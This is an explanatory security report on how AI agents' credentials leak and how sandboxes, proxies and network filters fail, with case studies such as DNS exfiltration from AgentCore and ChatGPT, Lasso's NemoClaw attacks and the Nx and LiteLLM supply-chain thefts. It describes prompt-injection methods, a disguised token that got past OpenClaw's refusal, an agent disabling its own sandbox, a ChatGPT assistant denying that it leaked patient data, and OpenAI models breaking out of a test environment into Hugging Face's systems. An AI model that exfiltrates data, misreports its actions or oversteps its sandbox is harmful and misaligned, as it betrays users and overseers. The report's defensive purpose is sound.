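### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy is a process outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests, so the agent never holds the secret itself. It is probably the strongest common protection against the theft of a token. Suppose the retailer's agent has to fetch last year's figures from the online drive:

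1. The retailer stores the drive's token outside the sandbox and specifies which address may receive it.
2. The harness starts the sandbox with a placeholder, a meaningless string, in the place where a script would look for the token.
3. The agent's script sends its request to the drive with the placeholder in it. The network rules leave no other way out, so the request goes to the proxy.
4. The proxy compares the destination with the address that the retailer approved. If they differ, it refuses the request or forwards it without the token.
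5. If they match, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to the drive over an encrypted connection.
6. The drive's reply comes back to the script through the proxy.

If the model prints all the environment variables to investigate an error, only the placeholder ends up in the conversation and the logs. A thief who copies it can't use it from another computer. The proxy has to read and change encrypted web requests, so the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate as if it were the drive's. Some programs don't accept it and need special treatment.

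A proxy can't tell whether the user wanted a request. If planted text leads the agent to delete files from the drive, the proxy adds the token to that request too, unless its rules also cover the type of request. Docker acknowledges a similar limit in Docker Sandboxes, which runs programming agents in microVMs. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* reports that code in the sandbox can't copy the user's login keys for other machines, but it can use them while it runs because the sandbox lets it request signatures. The token therefore still needs a narrow scope. The proxy also doesn't protect a real key left in the mounted folder.

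Proxies can also leak credentials into a sandbox. Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for AI-written code, disclosed that its proxy had forwarded the caller's own credential along with the request. Anyone who stole it could do anything the caller's account could, including reading files in the organization's other sandboxes. Daytona's proxy now removes the credential, a fix the company deployed less than five hours after receiving the report.

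### Docker Sandboxes and the kit that changed its destination

Docker Sandboxes uses a credential proxy on the host. Users can install kits, which are third-party packages that set up an agent and the services it needs. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records which web domains may receive the key. This should have prevented the kind of misdirection that affected Claude Code and LangSmith.

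Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker did not enforce the record. According to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not whether the request was going to an approved domain. Suppose the retailer's developer approves a kit that sends an Anthropic key to Anthropic. A month later, an attacker takes over the kit and publishes an update that names a different server. The next time the developer runs the kit, the proxy adds the real key and sends it to the attacker without asking for approval.

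The attacker didn't need to escape the microVM or get the key from the agent, which never saw it, because the proxy trusted with the key sent it out. Docker made the right decision when the developer approved the kit but didn't apply it when the proxy used the key. Similarly, Google's harness ran commands without first checking them against its list.

The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. PCQuest lists 13 integrations that shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google and Cursor. Kennedy demonstrated the theft with a test Anthropic key. An attacker must control a kit that the victim has already approved. The published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

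Victims would have had trouble noticing the leak. Docker's log recorded the allowed connection, but not that the proxy had added a key. A developer who used an affected version can check the log for unfamiliar destinations, or check each service's bills and usage records. Replacing the keys is safer if the kit changed while the developer was using that version.

Version 0.55.0 requires the destination to match one that the developer approved, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth credentials. If a stored approval doesn't name a destination, Docker treats the approval as missing, so some legitimate kits may stop working until their users approve them again. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

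### Which measure closes which path

| Failure | Measure that addresses it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code reads the credentials of AgentCore's execution role | Give the role few permissions, or no role if the job doesn't need one | Use the permissions that remain |
| An outsider tricks an agent's web tool into fetching the metadata address | Require a session token, or block the tool from reaching that address | Request a token with code that runs on the machine, if the address is open |
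| The starter toolkit creates an account-wide role | Write a separate role for each agent | Misuse that agent's own data |
| A code-review agent publishes the runner's secrets | Keep secrets out of the stage that reads outsiders' text, and check output before publishing it | Influence the work passed to the next stage |
| A changed address sends a token to the wrong server | Bind each token to approved destinations | Misuse the token at the right service |
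| An updated kit redirects a key | Check the destination at every use, and ask for approval again after a change | Persuade the user to approve the change |
| A proxy passes the caller's credential into the sandbox | Remove it before the request enters | Misuse any other credential inside |

Asking developers to approve a kit again is only useful if the request is specific. A developer told only that a kit has a new version will probably accept it. A message that the kit would now send the Anthropic key to an unfamiliar domain is easier to judge and appears much less often.

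None of the measures in the table helps once a thief has a working credential. The thief can use it until the owner notices the theft and revokes it, or until it expires.

Credential theft is hard to detect in AgentCore. Sonrai points out that CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, doesn't record who runs code in an interpreter unless customers turn that on. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* explains that CloudTrail does record the creation of an interpreter with a role attached, which can reveal an unexpectedly powerful interpreter before anyone uses it. When a thief uses stolen role credentials, the actions are logged under the interpreter and can look like its normal work. Daytona had the same difficulty because its systems couldn't distinguish a thief from the account's owner.

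A request for the credentials may be a warning sign. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* describes a rule that searches users' prompts to an agent for the metadata address, the names of AWS keys, and common injection phrases. It raises an alert even if the model refuses, which is useful because ordinary users rarely ask for such things. But the rule matches text, so rewording can defeat it as easily as Sonrai defeated AWS's filter. It also checks only what the caller sent, so it would miss instructions in the supplier's spreadsheet. Elastic advises investigators to check also whether anyone has used the role's credentials outside AgentCore, which is harder for a thief to disguise.

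The rule runs every ten minutes, which may be too slow. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who put decoy keys in 300 public container images. In the first 100 images, the median time before somebody used the AWS key was 51 seconds, and bots had used every one within 15 minutes. The bots were scanning image registries, so the figures may not apply to a secret published by a code-review agent. But they suggest that keys should be revoked automatically wherever they could become public, since someone who has to read an alert and log in to cancel the key will often be too late.

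Revoking a leaked key late can still prevent misuse. Thieves tested the decoy OpenAI keys soon after publication, then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image appeared, one key was used for 143 requests in a day, which exhausted the account's balance. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys and that buyers use them later.

Restricted permissions seem to have deterred the thieves in the experiment. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had them, and nobody used those keys for a request that would have consumed paid usage. An attacker who wants one company's files may be harder to deter than one looking for free access to a model. A 15-minute lifetime would have done little to protect the AWS keys, because bots used most of them within five minutes, but the OpenAI key would have expired long before anyone emptied the account.

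## Reported flaws in the isolation of code interpreters

Narrow mounts and credential proxies only work if the sandbox isolates the code it runs. Code that takes over the host can open folders that were never mounted and read the real keys inside the proxy. Code in a sandbox that is wrongly believed to be offline can send out the files it was given to work on. If one task leaves something running or altered in the sandbox, whoever supplied a file for that task can tamper with the next task. Researchers have reported all three failures in well-known products, and each needs a different fix.

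### Restrictions inside the programming language

The weakest kind of interpreter runs the model's code inside an ordinary program on the host and relies on the programming language to limit what the code can do. For example, it might block modules that open files or start programs, and it might remove dangerous functions before the code runs.

Python makes isolation very hard. Almost every Python value links to its type, types link to other types, and functions link to the module that defined them. Code that starts with a harmless number or an approved maths library can often follow these links to a function that the interpreter was supposed to have removed. The interpreter's developers have to find and cut every route, including those through each library they permit, and an update to any of those libraries can add new ones. Libraries written in C are a particular problem because they work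 directly on the program's memory, where Python's rules don't apply.

CrewAI's code interpreter had a flaw of this kind, one of four that CERT/CC listed in 2026. The interpreter was meant to run code in a Docker container, but if it couldn't reach Docker, it fell back on a restricted form of Python that code could escape by calling C functions. Stopping with an error would have been safer, and the owner would have known that the container was missing.

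A container or microVM isolates code beneath the language, so it limits what any system call can reach, whichever route the code takes through Python. WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a browser, is another option. Park's example is ChatGPT's Canvas, which runs code in a small virtual environment with restricted access to files.

### Escapes from stronger sandboxes

Isolation below the level of the programming language can fail too, though breaking it usually takes more effort. *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Firecracker, which AgentCore uses for its interpreters. Someone with administrator rights inside a microVM could crash the program that runs it, or possibly run code on the host. Running code on the host also required unusual conditions, such as a custom kernel in the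 microVM. Firecracker's developers fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1.

A more serious escape involved KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that Firecracker and most cloud companies use to run virtual machines. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, the independent researcher Paulos Yibelo broke out of a microVM in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, and gained administrator rights on the host. Vercel confirmed the flaw. According to the notice for his reward, an attacker could read and change other customers' data. Nobody had published the method or the affected versions, so outsiders could not judge how difficult the attack was.

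Yibelo received $50,000, and Google paid another researcher $250,000 for a different KVM escape. Judging by these sums, such flaws are probably harder to find than gaps in a restricted form of Python. Customers can do little about them except install updates or pay for a host they don't share.

Code in DeepSeek Harness, a program for running agents, could escape the sandbox without breaking the kernel or the virtual machine. The sandbox limited the agent's access to files but, on Linux, shared the host's network. Forkast reports that researchers at OX Security sent a single request from inside the sandbox to the harness's own control interface, which required no login. The request gave the session full access and turned off approval requests. The interface checked who was calling, but it relied on information the caller supplied and didn't examine the connection itself.

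The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) adds that an attacker's text could lead an agent to make this request. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.2-alpha.2. A sandbox's network rules therefore have to cover services on the host as well as the internet, and a control interface should require a login even from programs on the same machine.

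### Name lookups in AgentCore's Sandbox mode

An attacker can steal data from a sandbox without reaching the host if code in the sandbox can send the data out. BeyondTrust (2026), a company that sells access-control software, found a way to do this in AWS's AgentCore interpreter. In Sandbox mode, which AWS had advertised as completely isolated, code could not connect to outside websites, but it could still look up their numeric addresses through the domain name system (DNS).

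A lookup can carry data out of the sandbox because the sandbox sends the query to a nearby name server, which forwards it until it reaches the server responsible for the domain being looked up. Anyone who buys a domain can run that server and record every query it receives. Suppose the retailer's interpreter looks up a name that begins with the northern region's sales figure and ends with an attacker's domain. The attacker's server receives the figure as part of the query, even though no such website exists and the sandbox never contacted that server directly.

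The reply can carry data in the other direction, because the attacker's server can return a numeric address whose digits encode a few characters of a command. BeyondTrust's researchers combined the two directions into a connection that let them type commands and read the results.

This is slow because each part of a domain name can have at most 63 characters. BeyondTrust put up to 60 characters of encoded output in each lookup, which is 45 bytes in the encoding it used. A password or an access key fits in one or two lookups, but a one-megabyte customer list would take about 22,000, which a monitoring system might well notice.

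In the demonstration, the model read a spreadsheet containing planted instructions, then wrote code that contacted the researchers' server through lookups and waited for commands. The interpreter's execution role had permission to read a test storage account, so the researchers could list its files and copy out made-up customer records, keys and revenue figures. BeyondTrust notes that a malicious package could open the same channel, and that the interpreter comes with more than 270 outside libraries.

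### AWS's response

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on September 1, 2025, with an initial severity score of 8.1 out of 10. AWS reproduced it three days later and deployed a fix on November 1. On November 17 it told the researchers that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a sturdier one. Unit 42, which had found the same channel independently, sent AWS its own report the same day.

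On December 23, AWS decided to change the documentation instead of the product. A week later, it scored the flaw at 7.5 and gave the researcher who found it a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026. The Hacker News reported at the time that the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier security teams normally use to track a vulnerability.

AWS said the service worked as intended. Code in Sandbox mode has to look up S3's address to use its storage. The new documentation described "limited external network access" instead of complete isolation. AWS advised customers who needed full isolation to use VPC mode, in which the interpreter connects to a private network that the customer controls.

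That explains why the sandbox had to look up Amazon's own names, but not everyone else's. AWS could have allowed only lookups of Amazon's names, and it eventually seems to have done so. According to BeyondTrust, AWS closed the channel in Sandbox mode on April 15, 2026, a month after publication. By May, AWS's description of the mode mentioned access to S3 and no longer mentioned lookups. Articles from March describe the open channel as permanent, so their advice is out of date.

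### A test of the three network modes

Gebala (2026) ran the same script in every network mode on April 26, eleven days after the repair, as reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*. The third mode, Public, is meant to have full internet access. Gebala tested VPC mode twice, the second time with a DNS firewall, which controls which domain names the private network can look up.

| Mode | Lookups of outside names | Connections that worked |
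|---|---|---|
| Public | Succeeded | Any website |
| Sandbox | Failed | S3 only |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Succeeded | AgentCore, through a private link |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | Failed | AgentCore, through a private link |

The private network in this test had no route to the internet, and connections to outside websites timed out. DNS lookups still worked because AWS gives every private network a name server that resolves any domain name by default. VPC mode therefore needed the filter as well. AWS recommended both, but a customer who switched from Sandbox to VPC mode in late April without adding the filter would have reopened the channel that AWS had just closed.

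The filter Gebala set up allows lookups only for names ending in Amazon's own domain. The basic version costs $0.60 per million lookups, which is unlikely to deter anyone. The filter must block a lookup before it leaves the network. Blocking the later connection to the IP address is too late, because the lookup has already carried the data out.

Gebala checked only that outside names resolved, and did not run a server to collect leaked data. The conclusion is still fairly safe, since two research teams had already sent data out of Sandbox mode when its lookups worked. Gebala also did not test another possible leak in the repaired Sandbox mode. If the execution role can write to an attacker's storage, code could save files there through the permitted S3 connection. The remedy is a narrower role.

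A company checking its code interpreters can miss the ready-made one that AWS provides, because it appears in the AWS management console but not in the list that the API returns. An automated audit based on that list would not detect this interpreter even if every agent in the company used it.

### The same channel in ChatGPT

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the same gap as AWS's in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs Python. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access from that sandbox, but data could still leave through DNS lookups. ChatGPT shows the user the destination and asks for permission before it sends data to an outside service through an approved connection. Data sent through a lookup triggered no such request, because neither the model nor the interface treated running code as a way to send data.

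The researchers built a customized version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the assistant gave its assessment as usual. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

An attacker in this position can have the model reduce a document to the few sentences the attacker wants, so that only those need to go through the slow channel.

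OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than a month before the findings appeared.

### Allowlists that miss the real destination

Many agents can't work offline, so their owners allow a few destinations and block the rest. The filter must then determine each connection's actual destination, which is harder than it seems.

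Most web traffic is encrypted, but a program normally sends the website's name unencrypted at the start of a connection. A filter can compare that name with the allowlist without decrypting anything. The sandbox software that Anthropic publishes works this way by default, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that code can sometimes send a permitted name and reach a different site. This can happen when many websites share the same servers. A proxy that decrypts the traffic and reads the actual request offers stronger protection.

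Two parts of a filter can also read the same domain name differently. The security company Penligent describes a flaw in Claude Code that affected rules permitting every name with a certain ending. The filter accepted a specially written name because it had a permitted ending, but the code that looked up the address read only the beginning of the name and connected to another site. The researcher Aonan Guan reported the flaw, and Anthropic says it had found and fixed it before receiving his report.

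Vercel's filter looks stronger as described. Writing for Vercel in August, Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the filter runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't change it. It compares the stated name with the allowlist, checks the IP address against a separate list, and applies the same rules to DNS lookups. Tuttle also lists several ways other filters have failed, including open DNS lookups, names that two programs interpret differently, and an empty allowlist that permits everything.

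In October, the security startup AIR reported a way around this filter. Smalley (2026) describes the method in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. It uses digital certificates, the files that computers exchange to prove their identity. A certificate can contain web addresses where the recipient may look for information needed to verify it. In AIR's demonstration, code in the sandbox sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, that server sent a request containing the stolen data to the attacker's server. The filter did not block this because the sandbox had contacted only an approved destination.

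AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to a request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. The flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

The difficulty is understandable, since the fault lies partly in how other companies' servers check certificates. A proxy that ends the sandbox's encrypted connection and opens its own to the approved server might help, because it doesn't have to pass the certificate on. Vercel's filter can already do this for selected websites. Cutting off the network completely also stops the attack, which needs at least one approved server as a relay. Vercel offers that setting, which blocks lookups too, but sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default.

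### Leaks through approved services

Even a filter that identifies every destination correctly can't stop a leak to a service the agent is allowed to use. The security company Lasso demonstrated this on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw assistant in a sandbox. NemoClaw's rules are stricter than a plain allowlist because they also specify which programs may contact each website, so access to GitHub can be limited to Git, for example.

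*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two attacks. In the first, a user asked the assistant to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a repository that Lasso had prepared. The assistant downloaded the repository and installed its packages, which automatically ran a script. The script read a settings file containing the user's keys and submitted the contents to Lasso's repository as a proposed change. It used the programs that NemoClaw permits for GitHub and logged in with Lasso's account.

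OpenClaw refused to run an early version of the script because it contained a recognizable login token. Lasso then disguised the token, and OpenClaw ran the script. OpenClaw identified the script as malicious only after the keys had leaked.

The second attack used a malicious package. Its script scheduled itself to run repeatedly, so deleting the package would not stop it. The script then tried different pairs of programs and websites until it found one that was permitted, so the attacker didn't need to know the rules in advance. That pair reached the chat service Discord, where the script sent recent commands from the user's session.

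NVIDIA told Lasso that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure program, and that NemoClaw exists to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl replied that NemoClaw had not limited the impact here. The sandbox protected the host and enforced its rules correctly, but the user still lost the keys. The test used an early release and required four manual changes, including installing GitHub's command-line program and enabling a program for Discord. Lasso says that ordinary users would have made similar changes, and that later versions resolved three of the four.

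In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl proposes checking what data the agent sends as well as where it goes. The software would track which sensitive files the agent has read and stop it from sending data derived from them to an unrecognized server. In unclear cases, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's request. It would see only those two things, so text planted in a web page could not easily mislead it. Pearl would apply these checks only to outgoing traffic, because a user can restore a damaged file but can't recall leaked data.

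The proposal is sensible, but Lasso sells protection for AI systems, and Pearl gives no measurements of how well the checks work. GitHub would also count as a recognized server, so the simple rule might miss the first attack and leave the decision to the model. A limit on the account is more reliable. If a proxy let the assistant use GitHub only under the user's own account and for the user's own repositories, the script could not have submitted anything to Lasso's repositories.

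### Choosing egress rules

The retailer can combine these controls in several ways. The table compares four of them on the three kinds of leak described above.

| Egress rule | Name lookups | Relay through an approved server | Upload to an approved service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network and no lookups | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| No connections, but lookups allowed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Allowlist of websites, with filtered lookups | Closed | Open | Open |
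| Filtered lookups and a proxy that checks each request and account | Closed | Probably closed | Limited to approved accounts and actions |

Blocking all network access is the simplest rule and the easiest to test, but how much it limits an agent depends on the job. The interpreter that draws the sales chart can work offline because the harness can fetch the spreadsheet beforehand and deliver the chart afterwards. An agent needs network access if it has to download libraries or test a program against a live service.

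For jobs that need a connection, Tuttle suggests granting it only for as long as necessary. A sandbox can reach a package registry during setup and lose that access before it runs any code the model wrote. It might later get access to one storage folder to deliver its results, then none. This leaves less time for a leak, but a malicious package can still run code while it installs. The retailer should therefore install packages before it copies in private files or keys.

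A proxy that checks each request gives the finest control. It can allow one operation at one address, such as submitting a result, while blocking reads from the same service. But somebody has to write a rule for each service and update it when the service changes. The proxy also has access to everything the agent sends, so it becomes a valuable target for attackers.

### One file or session affecting the next

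A sandbox can also do harm without using the network, by changing the files it returns. Park demonstrated this on ChatGPT's interpreter in 2025. A planted instruction led the model to start a background process, a program that keeps running after the command that started it ends. The process watched a folder for new documents and replaced their links with links to a malicious site.

At the retailer, the planted instruction might arrive in a supplier's spreadsheet in the morning. That afternoon, in the same session, an employee uploads an invoice and asks the agent to correct the spelling. The agent does so, but the payment link in the returned file now leads to the attacker. The employee sends the invoice to customers, having no reason to connect it with the spreadsheet. The same process could also read each new document and, in a sandbox with open lookups, send the contents out.

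OpenAI resets the sandbox and stops background processes when a session ends, which confines the damage to one session. But Park notes that a session can last several hours. Starting a fresh sandbox for each task, or for each file from an outside source, would give a tampered file fewer chances to affect other files. Users would have to upload files again if a later task needed them.

Park also recommends disabling background processes, limiting which files code can change, and checking files for unexpected alterations. Stopping every leftover process after each command would have ended this attack, but it would also interrupt legitimate long calculations. Checking for alterations works well for files the agent was only supposed to read, but helps less with the invoice, which the employee had asked the agent to change.

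Just opening a file can also cause trouble. In June 2024, Park uploaded a spreadsheet with a link that caused an error ChatGPT's sandbox could not handle, and the user saw only a general failure message. A fix followed in December. The sandbox hadn't checked its input carefully enough, but the test didn't expose any data.

A new sandbox offers less protection if the agent's files carry over. Lasso's second attack on NemoClaw could outlast the original session because the script added an instruction to the file that defines OpenClaw's character and behavior. OpenClaw reads this file at the start of each session, so the instruction would influence all later work.

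The owner could make the file read-only or restore a clean copy before each session. Pearl told TechTalks that this has a real drawback, because many people use OpenClaw for its ability to update its own instructions. As a compromise, the agent could propose changes that take effect only after the user approves them outside the sandbox.

### What flaw reports can prove

A working demonstration proves that an attack path existed in one version of a product, with particular settings, on one date. Some reward programs require such a demonstration. Vercel, for example, paid only for attacks that researchers could carry out live, and rejected findings based solely on reading code. The proof can go out of date quickly, as it did with AgentCore, and it may depend on settings that few customers use.

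Such reports are poor evidence of how often data is stolen, because BeyondTrust, Check Point Research and Lasso all used test data or their own accounts. The absence of known victims is also weak evidence that theft is uncommon, since a few odd lookups or one extra request to GitHub would rarely attract attention.

Counting reported flaws doesn't help much in comparing vendors either. Researchers look for flaws where there is money or publicity, and Vercel, for example, offered rewards of up to $1 million in total. A competitor that offers no reward may have fewer published flaws because fewer people have looked. Official vulnerability lists are also incomplete, because a vendor can close a report as intended behavior, as AWS did.

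Most of those who found these flaws sell security products, so they gain when a flaw seems to discredit a whole class of defences. In Infosecurity Magazine, the head of the security company Acalvio concluded from the AgentCore case that perimeter controls, such as network filters, are inherently inadequate for AI agents. But AWS closed the channel in that case by tightening such a control. Vendors, by contrast, may avoid a costly repair and an embarrassing entry in a public database if they can describe a flaw as expected behavior or the customer's responsibility.

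The technical findings are more reliable than either side's interpretation, especially when several teams reach the same result. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 separately found open DNS lookups in AgentCore, while Check Point Research and OpenAI's own staff found them in ChatGPT. Two products are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, but anyone who runs an interpreter can check for it. Gebala's test of AgentCore's network modes took about six hours and cost eight cents.

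## Thefts and exposed secrets in deployed systems

Criminals have stolen tokens and keys from companies that make or use AI agents, and some victims have published detailed accounts. In three of the best documented thefts, the attackers found long-lived credentials in the ordinary software around the model and didn't have to trick the model itself.

### The Drift chat agent's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many companies give Drift an OAuth token to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesloft stored these tokens in Drift's AWS environment.

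Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, copied code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft stored its deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could also get into AWS.

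From August 8 until at least August 18, the thief used the tokens to copy large amounts of data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief retrieved information about customers, support cases, sales and users, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. They think credentials were the main goal. People sometimes paste a password into a support request, so one stolen token could expose many other secrets.

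Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims is probably in between, since a company may not know about a theft or prefer not to announce it.

The thefts from Salesforce ended when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to September 16. Salesloft could cancel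 the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves.

The thief took the tokens from the vendor's storage, so no sandbox around the chat agent would have prevented the theft. A customer could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records. Accepting the token only from Drift's published internet addresses might also have helped, because the thief connected through rented servers and the anonymity network Tor. But someone with access to Drift's own AWS environment might have been able to send requests from there.

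A similar theft in April 2026 began with an employee of Vercel, a hosting company, who used an outside AI tool made by Context.ai. According to a Context.ai statement reported by The Hacker News (2026), an intruder in Context.ai's systems probably took some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's account, moved from there into its internal systems, and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer, so its security team may never have assessed the tool.

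### The malicious Nx packages

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, gets 4.6 million downloads a week. According to Nx's *S1ngularity*, attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On August 26, 2025, they used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx for four hours.

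Malicious code in compromised Nx npm packages searched developers' computers for access tokens, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, and used any it found to help with the search. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes this as one of the first documented attacks of its kind.

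This reverses the usual order of a prompt injection, because the hostile program was already running on the computer and gave the agent instructions while posing as the user. A model can recognize a valuable file even if it has an unexpected name, and a request in plain English may look harmless to antivirus software. But the program had the user's file permissions, so uninstalling the AI tools would not have stopped the theft. Installing packages in a sandbox without the home directory or any real keys would have protected much more.

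The malware uploaded the secrets to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. Datadog Security Labs reports more than 2,000 unique secrets. GitHub disabled the repositories the next morning, but Wiz's *s1ngularity* estimates they had been public for about eight hours, long enough for the original attacker and others to download the contents.

On August 28, somebody began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. In about ten hours, this exposed more than 5,500 repositories belonging to over 400 users and organizations.

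Nx revoked every token that could publish the malicious packages. However, its extension for a popular code editor had been automatically installing the malicious versions for some developers. The timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that the team released a corrected extension five hours after discovering the problem.

### The malicious LiteLLM packages

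LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it, so a developer can have it installed without choosing it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

The code looked for environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. An agent's sandbox with a strict allowlist would have blocked that request, and a sandbox started without real credentials would have held little for the code to send.

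LiteLLM was itself the victim of an earlier theft. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the company ran all its build steps in one shared environment, which also held its permanent publishing credentials. One step downloaded the security scanner Trivy without specifying a version. After attackers compromised Trivy, it could read those credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which the malware steals developers' tokens and the thieves use them to infect more packages. The same campaign reached telnyx, another Python package.

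PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, which it says were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. It normally records about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute. At that rate there would have been about 258,000 installations in that time, so roughly 46% fetched a malicious version. These users had let their software download the newest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image specified exact versions and was unaffected.

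LiteLLM gives a much shorter period of about 40 minutes, which conflicts with PyPI's timeline, where the first malware report came 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is probably more accurate. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) had earlier reported over 40,000 downloads, perhaps for a shorter period.

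None of these figures measures the number of victims, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day, and some of the machines will have held no secrets or blocked the upload.

After 13 users reported the package, PyPI quarantined it, which stopped its distribution. LiteLLM replaced its keys, paused new releases, and published a clean version on March 30. Anyone who had run a malicious version still had to replace every credential on the affected machine.

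### Agents as victims and as thieves

In one case described by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, an attacker found an agent's control page open to the internet, asked the agent for the key to its model provider, and got it. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR estimated were worth about $600,000. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* recounts the case.

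This is the closest real-world case to the thefts Unit 42 staged. A login on the control page would have kept the attacker out, and a credential proxy would have left the agent with no real key to reveal. A spending limit might have exposed the theft sooner.

Attackers also use AI agents to steal secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who search GitHub with ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing by AI agents. In one intrusion, an agent found an application's secret in public code and used it to log in to the company's cloud. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from the service where the company kept its keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, but it corrected the mistake in about 28 seconds.

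In another campaign, which began on October 3, 2026, ARTEX agents stole API keys from AI applications reachable from the internet, including LiteLLM gateways. They tested each key and used the working ones to pay for more searching. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon disrupted the campaign on November 5, after the agents sent records of their work to its decoy servers. The records list hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

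In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

### Leaks in agent skills

Case reports start from a theft that somebody noticed, so they can't show how common careless handling of secrets is. On February 12, 2026, Chen and colleagues instead copied the full catalogue of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, and took a random sample of 17,022. They counted a leak whenever a credential reached a person or place that the skill had not declared and did not need for its stated purpose.

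The researchers first analysed the files without running them. They searched by keyword for skills that mentioned credentials. They then kept a skill if its instructions told the agent to do something with a credential, such as send or log it, if its instructions contained typical injection phrases, or if its code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156 skills.

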